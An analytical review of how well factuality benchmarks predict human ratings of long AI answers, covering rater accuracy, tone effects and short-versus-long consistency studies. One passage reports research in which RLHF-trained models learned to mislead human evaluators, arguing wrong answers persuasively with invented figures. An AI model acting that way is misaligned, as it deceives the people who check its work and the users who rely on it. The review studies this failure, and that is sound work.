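Suppose raters judge 60.8% of claims correctly, whether the claims are true or false. A model with a true precision of 0.90 gets credit for 60.8% of its true claims and 39.2% of its false ones, so its measured precision is:

0.90 × 0.608 + 0.10 × 0.392 = 0.586

For a model with a true precision of 0.70, the same calculation gives:

0.70 × 0.608 + 0.30 × 0.392 = 0.543

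One model makes three times as many false claims as the other, but their scores are about 0.59 and 0.54. With these raters, it would take about 1,000 claims per model to shrink the margin of error on the difference to the size of the difference itself, compared with about 30 with perfect raters. That is twice as many claims as in the study outlined earlier. Rating errors would also weaken any correlation with a benchmark, as the reliability formula implies.

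Taking a majority vote helps only a little. If three independent raters are each right 60.8% of the time, their majority verdict is right 66% of the time, and real raters probably aren't independent, since they tend to find the same claims difficult. Using more accurate raters helps much more. With raters who are right 90.9% of the time, the two models would score 0.83 and 0.66, which preserves 16 of the 20 points between them.

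We have only assumed that raters misjudge true and false claims equally often. Huang and colleagues' hidden claims were mostly false, so the 60.8% is little evidence of how often experts reject true claims. Suppose raters accept every true claim and miss 40% of the false ones. The two models would then score 0.94 and 0.82. The gap would shrink less, to 12 points, but both models would look more accurate than they are, and a reader using the scores to estimate how many errors to expect would get a number 40% too low.

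### What sways raters

Neither calculation accounts for raters treating some models differently from others. Several experiments suggest that they do, because how an answer sounds affects whether people notice its errors.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to tell five models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes in a cautious, uncertain tone and sometimes in an authoritative, persuasive one. Paid online crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. For factual errors, they were asked to check Wikipedia or Google. The authors also carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

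| Tone the model was told to use | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three tones in the opposite order to the authors, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. Cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The authors' figures are rough, since they checked only about 60 answers in each of five writing styles, and the people checking them were also testing the hypothesis. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

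Yet the crowd workers agreed fairly well on factual errors in an earlier part of the same project, scoring 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. Agreement can be high even when most raters miss most errors, because raters who miss the same error agree that the text is correct.

Training can make the problem worse if it rewards a model for pleasing its raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually rewards answers that score well with a program trained to imitate people's judgments. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage and were offered a bonus for being correct, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.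 In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to test a computer program the model had written.

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
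| Reading, judgments by people without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first version of the reading task, evaluators gave the wrong verdict on 58.5% of all the trained model's outputs, which is worse than chance. The model had learned to argue more consistently and to invent more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as evidence that the answer was correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it misled people far less often, so the cause seems to be the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

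The time limit must explain some of this, since the passages were about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The models were also small and dated from 2023. But a rater who has to check a page of text in a few minutes is in much the same position as these readers, and companies also train today's chatbots on human preferences.

A friendly style has a similar effect on ordinary users. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked a question of a chatbot presented as a health assistant and got false information. They found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some participants also saw a warning icon or a button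 for checking the reply, but trust fell only among those who clicked the button. Some could choose whether to click, and those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also found that a warm tone made people agree more with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Some users in their study always checked facts and others never did, so an average over untrained raters depends partly on who is in the group.

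These effects can reverse the ranking of two models. In a hypothetical example, model A writes plainly and has a precision of 0.90, and raters miss 40% of its false claims. Model B writes assertively and has a precision of 0.85, and raters miss 70% of its false claims. Raters would score A at 0.94 and B at 0.955. A benchmark that correctly ranked A first would then seem to predict human ratings poorly, while one that rewarded confident guessing might seem to predict them well.

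### Preference votes, crowd workers and experts

The most common human ratings are preferences, in which people pick the answer they like better or score an answer's overall quality. Wen and colleagues note that the users who vote on public chatbot rankings are untrained and may spend only a minute on each judgment. Such votes measure accuracy only indirectly. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers mark errors in 900 texts and a separate group score the same texts for quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. In their experiment on tone, quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. A model could therefore rise in a preference ranking while its answers became less accurate.

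Asking crowd workers directly about factual errors is better in principle, but telling them to search doesn't guarantee that they will. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour. This implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair, which leaves little time to look anything up. The workers' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. When the researchers paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt, workers marked the answer as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

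Other comparisons also raise doubts about crowd workers' reliability. On general text-labelling tasks, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that crowd workers agreed with other human coders less than those coders agreed with each other. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to discourage workers from using a chatbot to do the task, which is now a risk in any online rating study. Researchers who adjudicated a sample of disagreements between crowd workers and the automatic checker SAFE sided with SAFE in most cases.

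Experts know more and, given time, can search further, but Huang and colleagues found that even doctoral students with a financial incentive and a familiar subject did not judge hard claims reliably. The 60.8% figure doesn't establish that experts are no better than crowd workers, because no crowd workers judged the same claims.

### Ratings that come with evidence

Arguably, most of these failures come from haste or vague instructions, and a stricter procedure removes much of the error. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes such a procedure. Three annotators read the question and the full answer, inspected possible sources and labelled each claim. They recorded the web address and the passage behind each verdict, and marked the exact words that were wrong in a false claim. Two other people discussed the difficult cases and chose the final label. As a test, two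 new annotators labelled 50 of the claims again, using the passages the first group recorded. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims.

This is strong evidence that people can judge a claim reliably once they have the right passage. It is weaker evidence that they can find the passage, because the new annotators didn't have to search. If the first annotator overlooks a paper that contradicts a claim, everyone who later reads the recorded passage will probably make the same mistake. The experts in Huang and colleagues' project had to search for evidence themselves, and they improved a great deal when an AI checker showed them what they had missed. Searching may therefore be harder than judging, at least for technical claims.

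The stricter procedure costs about $7.50 per claim, so the study outlined earlier, with 30 models and 500 claims from each, would cost about $112,500. That is expensive for a university group but small compared with what a large AI developer spends on a model.

Researchers should therefore compare benchmark scores with ratings of individual claims, made by people who know the subject, have time to search, and record their evidence. Raters should see only enough context to understand each claim, which should reduce the influence of a confident or friendly tone, although these experiments didn't test this. Raters can use AI to find sources, as long as researchers don't later use the ratings to validate the same AI system.

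The researchers should also hide claims already known to be true or false among the rest, as Huang and colleagues did, but with about equal numbers of each and some written in each model's style. They could then estimate how often raters miss a false claim and how often they reject a true one, and correct each model's score. The corrected precision is the measured precision minus the miss rate, divided by one minus the sum of the two error rates. In the invented example, Model A's 0.94 becomes (0.94 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.90, and Model B's 0.955 becomes (0.955 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.85, which restores the correct order. The correction also magnifies sampling error, more than threefold for Model B, so it can't make a study reliable if its raters miss most of the errors.

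## Comparisons of benchmark scores and human ratings across models

No published study appears to compare scores on a benchmark like SimpleQA with human checks of the same models' long answers. The closest recent study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), tested one set of models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all 817 TruthfulQA questions and a set of long-form prompts. But a program, rather than people, graded the long answers by extracting claims and comparing each with ten web search results.

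Two earlier studies compared closed-form scores with human ratings across several models. People rated single sentences in one study and said which response they preferred in the other.

### TruthfulQA's multiple-choice and written answers

In 2021, Lin and colleagues tested four families of models, each in several sizes, on both the multiple-choice and the written version of TruthfulQA, and rated the written answers themselves. Larger models generally did worse on both versions. In the GPT-Neo/J family, which resembles GPT-3, the largest model was 17 percentage points less truthful than the smallest on the written version and 12 points less truthful on multiple choice.

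The researchers took this as evidence that the trend didn't come from how they rated the written answers, which seems fair. But they didn't report a correlation between the two versions, and whether the two agree depends on which human rating we use. The table shows the ratings of the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Family | Truthful, smallest to largest | Truthful and informative, smallest to largest |
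|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37.0% to 20.4% | 14.2% to 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 43.6% to 26.8% | 10.3% to 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 35.4% to 29.3% | 12.4% to 20.8% |
| UnifiedQA | 58.0% to 54.0% | 8.0% to 19.1% |

Multiple-choice scores follow the same trend as human ratings of truthfulness, but the opposite trend to ratings of whether answers are both true and informative. Small models often gave answers that were true but useless. When asked what would happen if a penny dropped from the top of the Empire State Building hit you, the smallest GPT-3 answered that the penny would fall to the ground, while the largest answered that you would be killed. Choosing models by their multiple-choice scores would have tended to favor those that gave fewer answers that were both true and informative.

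The ranking of models also depended on the choice of questions. Larger models generally scored lower on TruthfulQA, and they may be better at reproducing the misconceptions it targets. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words per question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, larger models did better in every family. The two sets of short questions had nearly the same wording but ranked the same models in roughly opposite orders, so at most one can match the order that human checks of long answers would give. For long answers on ordinary topics, the trivia is probably the better guide. The TruthfulQA trend also changed in newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, whose multiple-choice scores rose again at the largest sizes.

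The same data show how well GPT-judge, the model trained to imitate the human ratings, ranks models. For 19 combinations of model and prompt, Lin and colleagues list the share of answers that people rated true and the share that GPT-judge rated true. The two shares differ by 1.6 percentage points on average and rank 165 of the 171 pairs of combinations in the same order.

Three of the six reversals involve the prompt that made GPT-3 write in the style of a long blog post. People rated 35.7% of those answers true, while the judge labeled 40.5% true, which moved that prompt up three places. Agreement between the judge and people on individual answers was also lower for that prompt, with a kappa of about 0.57, compared with 0.88 for the same model under the standard prompt.

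GPT-judge's training data included every TruthfulQA question with true and false reference answers, an advantage that a general-purpose checker wouldn't have. Even so, it did poorly on a human participant's answers to 250 of the questions. Raters judged 94% of these answers true, but GPT-judge agreed with the raters on only 89.5%, so a program that called every answer true would have done better. A judge that does well on GPT-3, which makes frequent errors, may therefore do worse on newer models that rarely make them.

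### Llama 2 and human preferences

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, made a much broader comparison, but of only four models. These were versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, which otherwise differed little. The researchers collected 160 benchmark scores for each version from more than 20 tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading, maths and coding.

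2,104 paid annotators compared Llama's responses with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three annotators saw each pair and rated which response they preferred, and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged these ratings into 55 scores per model for different kinds of request, such as factual questions, writing and coding. They correlated every benchmark score with every human score.

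Most correlations between benchmark scores and human ratings were strong and positive. NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, which contain short factual questions with reference answers, were among the benchmarks that correlated best with human ratings overall. The researchers conclude that benchmarks can serve as inexpensive proxies for human evaluation.

There were exceptions, some closely related to truthfulness. Human scores for open question answering were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. Human scores for adversarial dishonesty, adversarial harmfulness and safety correlated negatively with most benchmarks, so models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings from annotators on those prompts.

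These human scores all measure which response annotators preferred, not how accurate the responses were. In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's experiments, factual errors lowered people's quality scores much less than refusals did. Even the most relevant category, factual questions, includes requests such as "What is the tallest mountain in the world?", which don't need a long answer. The benchmarks didn't include TruthfulQA or SimpleQA.

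Each correlation rests on only four data points, so 160 benchmarks unrelated to human ratings would give about 16 correlations above 0.8 and another 16 below −0.8 by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues find it promising that every kind of human score correlated, positively or negatively, with at least some benchmarks, but random numbers would probably have given the same result.

There are probably too many positive correlations for chance to be the main explanation. They more likely reflect general capability, since the larger versions were better at most things and annotators liked them more. Word sorting, in which the model alphabetizes a list of words, had one of the highest average correlations of any benchmark. That task probably doesn't measure factual accuracy, so the similar result for TriviaQA doesn't show that annotators were responding to factual knowledge.

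The negative correlations probably also reflect size. When prompts were adversarial or concerned safety, annotators seem to have rated the larger versions less favorably against GPT-3.5 than the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that such prompts may more easily mislead capable models. Another possibility is that the larger versions refused more often and annotators disliked the refusals. The preference data don't show which explanation is right, so the correlations are weak evidence that models with better benchmark scores are less honest. The lack of correlation for open question answering is no more reliable, because it is based on the same four models.

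The researchers also applied singular value decomposition to the full table of correlations (160 rows by 55 columns). This method breaks a table down into independent patterns, and they found three. They interpret the first as general ability and the others as subtler differences, for example in safety. But with only four models, such a table can't contain more than three patterns.

To see why, suppose the models score 60, 64, 70 and 78 on some benchmark. Computing a correlation involves subtracting the average, 68, which leaves −8, −4, 2 and 10. These numbers have to sum to zero, so once we know three of them we know the fourth. Each benchmark or human score therefore has only three free numbers, and correlations computed this way can contain at most three independent patterns. Random scores would normally give three as well. Kendall's tau doesn't involve subtracting averages, and the researchers'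 table of taus has four patterns.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores could predict human scores. They fitted a linear equation to the scores of three models, used it to predict the human scores of the fourth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. Most predictions were close to the actual scores. However, with around 150 benchmark scores and only three models, infinitely many equations fit the data perfectly. The standard way of choosing one amounts to taking a weighted combination of the three known human scores, with weights that depend on how similar the models' benchmark results are.

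Predicting human ratings from benchmark scores should work well for a series of models that differ mainly in size, especially for the two middle ones. Size alone might predict the ratings equally well. Predicting the ratings of another developer's model would have been a harder and more useful test. The researchers warn against reading too much into the result because the sample is small.

### Medical exams and clinicians' ratings

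A medical study compared fewer models but used a better criterion, because clinicians judged whether long answers were correct. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's Flan-PaLM on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model scored 67.6%, more than 17 points above the previous record. It also wrote answers to questions that members of the public ask, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" Clinicians judged that only 61.9% of these answers agreed with the scientific consensus.

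The researchers then turned Flan-PaLM into a new model, Med-PaLM, using a method they call instruction prompt tuning. They left Flan-PaLM's parameters unchanged and trained a set of numbers that goes in front of each prompt. They trained these numbers on a small set of instructions and examples from a panel of clinicians.

| | MedQA score | Long answers in line with consensus | Long answers that could lead to harm |
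|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 67.6% | 61.9% | 29.7% |
| Med-PaLM | 67.2% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| Clinicians | – | 92.9% | 6.5% |

Med-PaLM's exam score comes from the paper on its successor, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023). The two models' scores differ by about five of MedQA's 1,273 test questions, but the share of their long answers that agreed with the consensus differs by almost 31 percentage points. The tuning used few examples and changed none of the original parameters, so it can't have added much medical knowledge. It must mainly have changed how the model used its existing knowledge, and the exam score didn't reflect that change.

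The ratings are limited, however, because only one clinician from a group of nine judged each answer, and did so as a whole without checking its individual claims. Clinicians had also supplied the tuning examples, so Med-PaLM may have learned to write in a style that clinicians like, which could explain some of the improvement. Checking individual claims would have shown how much.

MedQA scores were a better predictor of the next improvement, from Med-PaLM to Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, and its long answers to 240 deliberately difficult questions got better ratings than Med-PaLM's on every criterion. Exam scores may therefore reflect large gains in knowledge that also improve long answers, but not large gains that come from using the same knowledge better.

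### When raters judge support instead of truth

A model can also do well with human raters and badly on a benchmark. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to support its answers with word-for-word quotations from pages found by web search. Paid raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the answer was true.

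The best version of GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of 115 short factual questions from NaturalQuestions and on 67% of 121 questions from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. But the researchers found no improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, where GopherCite's answers rarely counted as true when compared with the reference answers.

Menick and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a real quotation can support a false claim, for instance if it comes from a page about a fictional world. The raters judged only the quotation they were given and weren't asked to look for contrary evidence, so the 80% and 67% measure how often the quotations supported the claims, not how often the claims were true. Someone who used these ratings as the criterion might conclude that TruthfulQA predicts human judgments of accuracy poorly, even though the raters hadn't judged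 whether the claims were true.

TruthfulQA's questions also differ in that they focus on misconceptions. Many web pages repeat these, so supporting quotations are probably less trustworthy there than on most topics. GopherCite's poor TruthfulQA result therefore doesn't show that its answers to ordinary questions were often false.

The same human ratings allow a small comparison of short and longer answers. Menick and colleagues tested versions of GopherCite trained on examples that raters had approved, and versions trained further by reinforcement learning. They also tried generating many answers and using a program that predicts human preferences to pick the best. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

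| Version | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Approved examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Approved examples, best of many | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of many | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Five of the six pairs rank in the same order on short questions and on explanations. The exception is the top two, and the choice between them would matter most to a developer. The version trained on approved examples led by 5 points on short questions and trailed by 9 on explanations. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so either gap could be due to chance. All four are versions of one model, so they provide little evidence about differences between developers.

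### Agreement among automatic scores

Newer leaderboards cover more models, but they don't have human ratings for every model's answers. They can only show whether models that do well on short questions also do well on other factual tasks, according to LLM judges. If models ranked completely differently from task to task, short-question scores would be unlikely to predict human ratings of answers across all those tasks.

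For the FACTS Leaderboard of December 2025, Cheng and colleagues scored 15 models on four tasks. In the closed-book task, models answer short factual questions from memory. In the search task, they can use a search engine. In the grounding task, they write a long response based on a supplied document, and the response fails if it makes any claim the document doesn't support. The fourth task uses images.

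Rank correlations calculated from the published scores are low, at 0.28 between closed-book and grounding, 0.23 between closed-book and search, and 0.04 between grounding and search. With 15 models, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.27 to 0.69, so a moderate relationship is possible but a very strong one is unlikely. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on closed-book questions and fourteenth on grounding. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth on closed-book questions, second on grounding and last on search.

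Some of this disagreement is expected because a model can score well on grounding by sticking to the document, whatever it remembers. The result is therefore more relevant to document summaries than to long answers from memory. Errors by the judges may also have lowered the correlations. On 320 responses that people had checked, the two grounding judges agreed with the human verdict 76% and 72% of the time, while calling every response grounded would have agreed with it 79% of the time. Cheng and colleagues chose these judges because they did better than others on a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses.

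The FACTS image task and Bang and colleagues' HalluLens are more relevant because both require models to write free responses that draw on their own knowledge. Both also measure errors separately from omissions. HalluLens uses precision and recall at 32, and the FACTS image task scores answers for contradictions and for coverage of the essential facts. The table gives the rank correlations between these measures and two ways of scoring the short questions.

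| Short-question score | HalluLens precision | HalluLens recall | FACTS images, no contradiction | FACTS images, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of all questions | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Right answers out of questions attempted | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

In both datasets, the share of all questions answered correctly is more closely related to how much correct information the long responses contain, while accuracy on attempted questions is more closely related to how well they avoid errors. This makes sense, because only accuracy on attempted questions rises when a model declines a question it would have answered wrongly. That score would therefore be more useful to someone looking for false claims in long answers, although Cheng and colleagues rank models by accuracy on all questions.

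The evidence for this pattern is weak. HalluLens covers 13 models and FACTS 15, so chance could explain any of the differences in the table. In FACTS, the second score is better at predicting contradictions only because of one model, GPT-5 mini. It declined 68% of the closed-book questions and ranked 14th out of 15 on accuracy, but it was the best at avoiding contradictions in the image task. Without GPT-5 mini, the two short-question scores correlate almost equally with avoiding contradictions, at 0.57 and 0.56. In HalluLens, the pattern remains when GPT-4o is excluded.

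The short and long prompts in these datasets also cover different facts, so a difference in a model's scores might come from the topics rather than the answer length. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) removes that problem by using questions about the same facts in both forms. It reports that its LLM judge agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short responses and 94.8% of the long ones.

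## Experiments that ask for the same fact in short and long answers

When short and long prompts ask for the same facts, researchers can distinguish gaps in a model's knowledge from mistakes it makes while writing a longer answer. Suppose a model correctly answers 1936 when asked only for the year Ida Marlowe's bridge opened, but writes 1938 in her biography. Unless the first answer was a lucky guess, the model had learned the date and made the mistake while writing the biography. If it gives a wrong date both times, it probably never learned the right one.

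These experiments use LLM judges or automatic checkers to score both short and long answers. They therefore test whether accuracy carries over from short answers to long ones, but not whether people rate the more accurate long answers as more truthful.

### Five facts, asked separately and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* introduced a test called SLAQ in October 2025. The researchers chose 600 English Wikipedia articles in 15 categories, half popular and half obscure. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long question asking for the same five facts. The long question about the Punic Wars, for example, asks when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions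 by hand and corrected 77.

Sixteen open models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters answered the questions from memory. Each short question went in a separate prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked each of the 3,000 facts right or wrong in both formats. A fact missing from the long answer counted as wrong.

S is 1 if the model gets a fact right in the short answer and 0 if it doesn't, and L is the same for the long answer. Short accuracy is the average of S, and long accuracy is the average of L. Alignment is the share of facts for which S equals L. Signed alignment is the average over all facts of a score that is +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if they differ.

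Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in either format. All but the two smallest models did better on the short questions. Alignment was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model, and signed alignment ranged from −0.51 to −0.01.

The researchers treat the negative signed alignment as their most important result because it means that models got a fact wrong in both answers more often than they got it right in both. But a fact's signed score always equals S + L − 1, where S and L are 1 if the short and long answers are correct and 0 if they are wrong. The average is therefore short accuracy plus long accuracy minus 1, which is negative whenever the two accuracies add up to less than 100%, however consistent the model is.

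### How much of the agreement is chance

Alignment of 75% sounds high, but two unrelated sets of verdicts would also agree fairly often. Take a model that gets 45% of facts right in short answers and 38% in long ones. If the verdicts were independent, both would be right 0.45 × 0.38 = 17% of the time and both wrong 0.55 × 0.62 = 34% of the time, so they would match on 51% of facts. Kappa is then:

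(0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

The model therefore achieves about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The two accuracies and the alignment also determine how often each combination occurs.

| | Right in long answer | Wrong in long answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in short answer | 29% | 16% | 45% |
| Wrong in short answer | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Total | 38% | 62% | 100% |

This model has a 64% chance of getting a fact right in the long answer if it gets the fact right when asked for it alone, and a 16% chance if it gets it wrong alone. The short answer therefore helps predict whether the fact will be right in the long answer, but more than a third of the facts the model got right alone are wrong or missing there.

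Because alignment hardly varied between models, the researchers concluded that this level of consistency is intrinsic to current models and doesn't improve with size. But the better models may be more consistent than the weaker ones when measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A model with accuracies of 25% and 24% would have an alignment of 63% by chance, so an alignment of 75% gives it a kappa of only 0.32. With accuracies of 52% and 47%, the same alignment gives a kappa of 0.50.

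Some of the mismatch also comes from errors by the judge, which disagreed with a human on about 8% of short responses and 5% of long ones in a sample of 50 topics. If its errors in the two formats are independent, it would report a mismatch on about 12% of the facts that had none. Correcting for this would lower the estimated mismatch from 25% to about 17%.

The researchers also switched off components of four of the models one at a time to see which ones produced each answer. The components behind the short and long answers overlapped slightly more when a model got the fact right in both formats (0.32 on average) than when it got the fact right in only one (0.27). This difference might only reflect wording, because two correct answers tend to contain the same name or date, while a correct answer and a wrong one contain different words.

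### The same comparison with larger models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on paired short and long prompts. They mainly studied how models express uncertainty but also measured accuracy. They took facts about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases from the database Wikidata. Each long prompt lists several facts to cover, such as a film's director, running time and awards, and each of these facts also has its own short question.

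The prompts included an instruction to say when unsure, and GPT-4o compared the answers not marked as uncertain with the reference answers. The table shows the share of facts each model got right, leaving out those it marked as uncertain.

| Model | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 78.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7% | 73.7% |
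| Llama 3 70B | 75.2% | 70.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.3% | 58.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.8% | 48.7% |

Nine of the ten models were less accurate in long answers than in short ones, and the average drop across all ten was 5.4 percentage points. But the ranking barely changed. Claude and GPT-4 swapped places, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-3.5 tied, and the other models kept their positions. The correlation between short-answer and long-answer accuracy, calculated from these scores, is 0.98, with a 95% interval of 0.90 to 0.99.

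Claude's and DeepSeek-Chat's scores need some caution, because the short and long tests may not have covered quite the same facts for those two models. Yang and colleagues also report how often each model correctly stated the facts it knew, how often it admitted not knowing the others, and a weighted average of the two. We can use these figures to calculate the share of facts each model knew, which should be the same in both formats. It is nearly the same for eight models, but for Claude it is 87% in the short test and 75% in the long one, and for DeepSeek-Chat it is 80% and 74%. Claude's 11-point drop in score may therefore be exaggerated. The other eight models rank in the same order in both formats.

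In HalluLens, a similar short-question score correlated with long-form precision at only 0.60. The contrast suggests that answer length has little effect on how models rank, and that the weaker correlation in HalluLens comes more from asking about different facts and letting each model choose what to include. The ten models here also range from very weak to fairly strong, which raises any correlation. The short questions exaggerated the differences near the top, with GPT-4 leading GPT-3.5 by 7.5 points in short answers and 3.2 in long ones.

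### Why the fifth fact is wrong more often than the first

In SLAQ's long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact the prompt asked for to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers suggest that supplying several facts places a growing load on the model.

Part of the fall is probably explained more simply by o3-mini's tendency to write the easier questions first. Most models got between 30% and 50% of the short questions right, so the 51.3% accuracy for the first item is higher than their usual accuracy when answering one question at a time. It would be odd if putting a fact first in a list of five made it easier to recall. The researchers could check this by comparing short accuracy for the first and fifth questions, or by shuffling the order in the long prompt. Small models may also stop before they reach the last item, and the judge counts the missing answer as an error.

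### What happens when the answer gets longer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, varied length more directly. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They changed only the requested length, from around 100 words to around 500. An automatic checker compared each claim with a Wikipedia page and, if the page didn't support it, with Google search results.

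Precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These drops are small compared with SLAQ's, but if a 500-word biography makes five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it contains almost nine times as many false claims.

The checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.31% of the 786 claims they examined. It disagreed on the other 10.69%, a larger figure than the entire drop it measured. Longer biographies contain more obscure details, which are harder to confirm online even when they are true. The checker may therefore wrongly reject a larger share of claims in longer biographies, which would account for some of the measured drop.

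Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the drop. One was that the model loses accuracy when a lot of text precedes the sentence it is writing. They had GPT-4o write a section of varying length on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. Precision in the career section was 92.5% when the first section had about 100 words and 92.3% when it had about 400. The result was similar when the first section covered the person's private life instead, so they rejected this explanation.

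They preferred the explanation that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. To test this, they compared separate 400-word texts on each of two parts of someone's life with a single 400-word text divided equally between the same two parts. For early life and career, GPT-4o's precision was 86.0% in the separate texts and 88.3% in the divided one. The gains for the other pairs of topics were also between 2 and 3 points.

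This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned too few facts or too few were on record. There may be so little on record about a minor actor's childhood that nobody could write 400 accurate words about it. Either way, a model's long-form precision depends on how much the user asks for, so predicting it from a benchmark score requires specifying a length.

### Why errors come in runs

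The third explanation was that one error leads to another, and the SLAQ results seem to support it. After a correct answer, a model got the next fact right about 45% of the time, and this rose to 57% after four correct answers in a row. After an error, it got the next fact right about 30% of the time, and this fell to 24% after three errors in a row.

But runs like these appear even if no answer affects the next. Suppose half the topics are easy and half are hard. A model gets each fact right 60% of the time on easy topics and 20% of the time on hard ones, and its answers within a topic are independent. After four right answers, the topic is almost certainly easy, so the next answer is likely to be right too. The table compares this invented case with the SLAQ results.

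| What came just before | Next fact right in SLAQ | Next fact right in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 30% | 33% |
| Four right answers | 57% | 60% |
| A right answer | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong answers | 24% | 24% |

The invented case nearly reproduces all four numbers, even though no error in it causes another. We should expect such runs because SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure articles, and the averages combine strong and weak models.

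A better test compares claims within the same answer. Zhao and colleagues marked each claim in GPT-4o's biographies as supported or unsupported, subtracted the answer's average from each mark, and correlated each result with the next. Subtracting the average removes most of the difference between easy and hard topics. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, where a single mistake can make two claims false.

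They also planted an error in the first sentence of a biography, for example moving Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The remaining sentences were 91.2% precise, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. They concluded that errors have at most a weak, short-lived effect on what follows. But little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, and a mistake about the person's profession might cause more errors later on.

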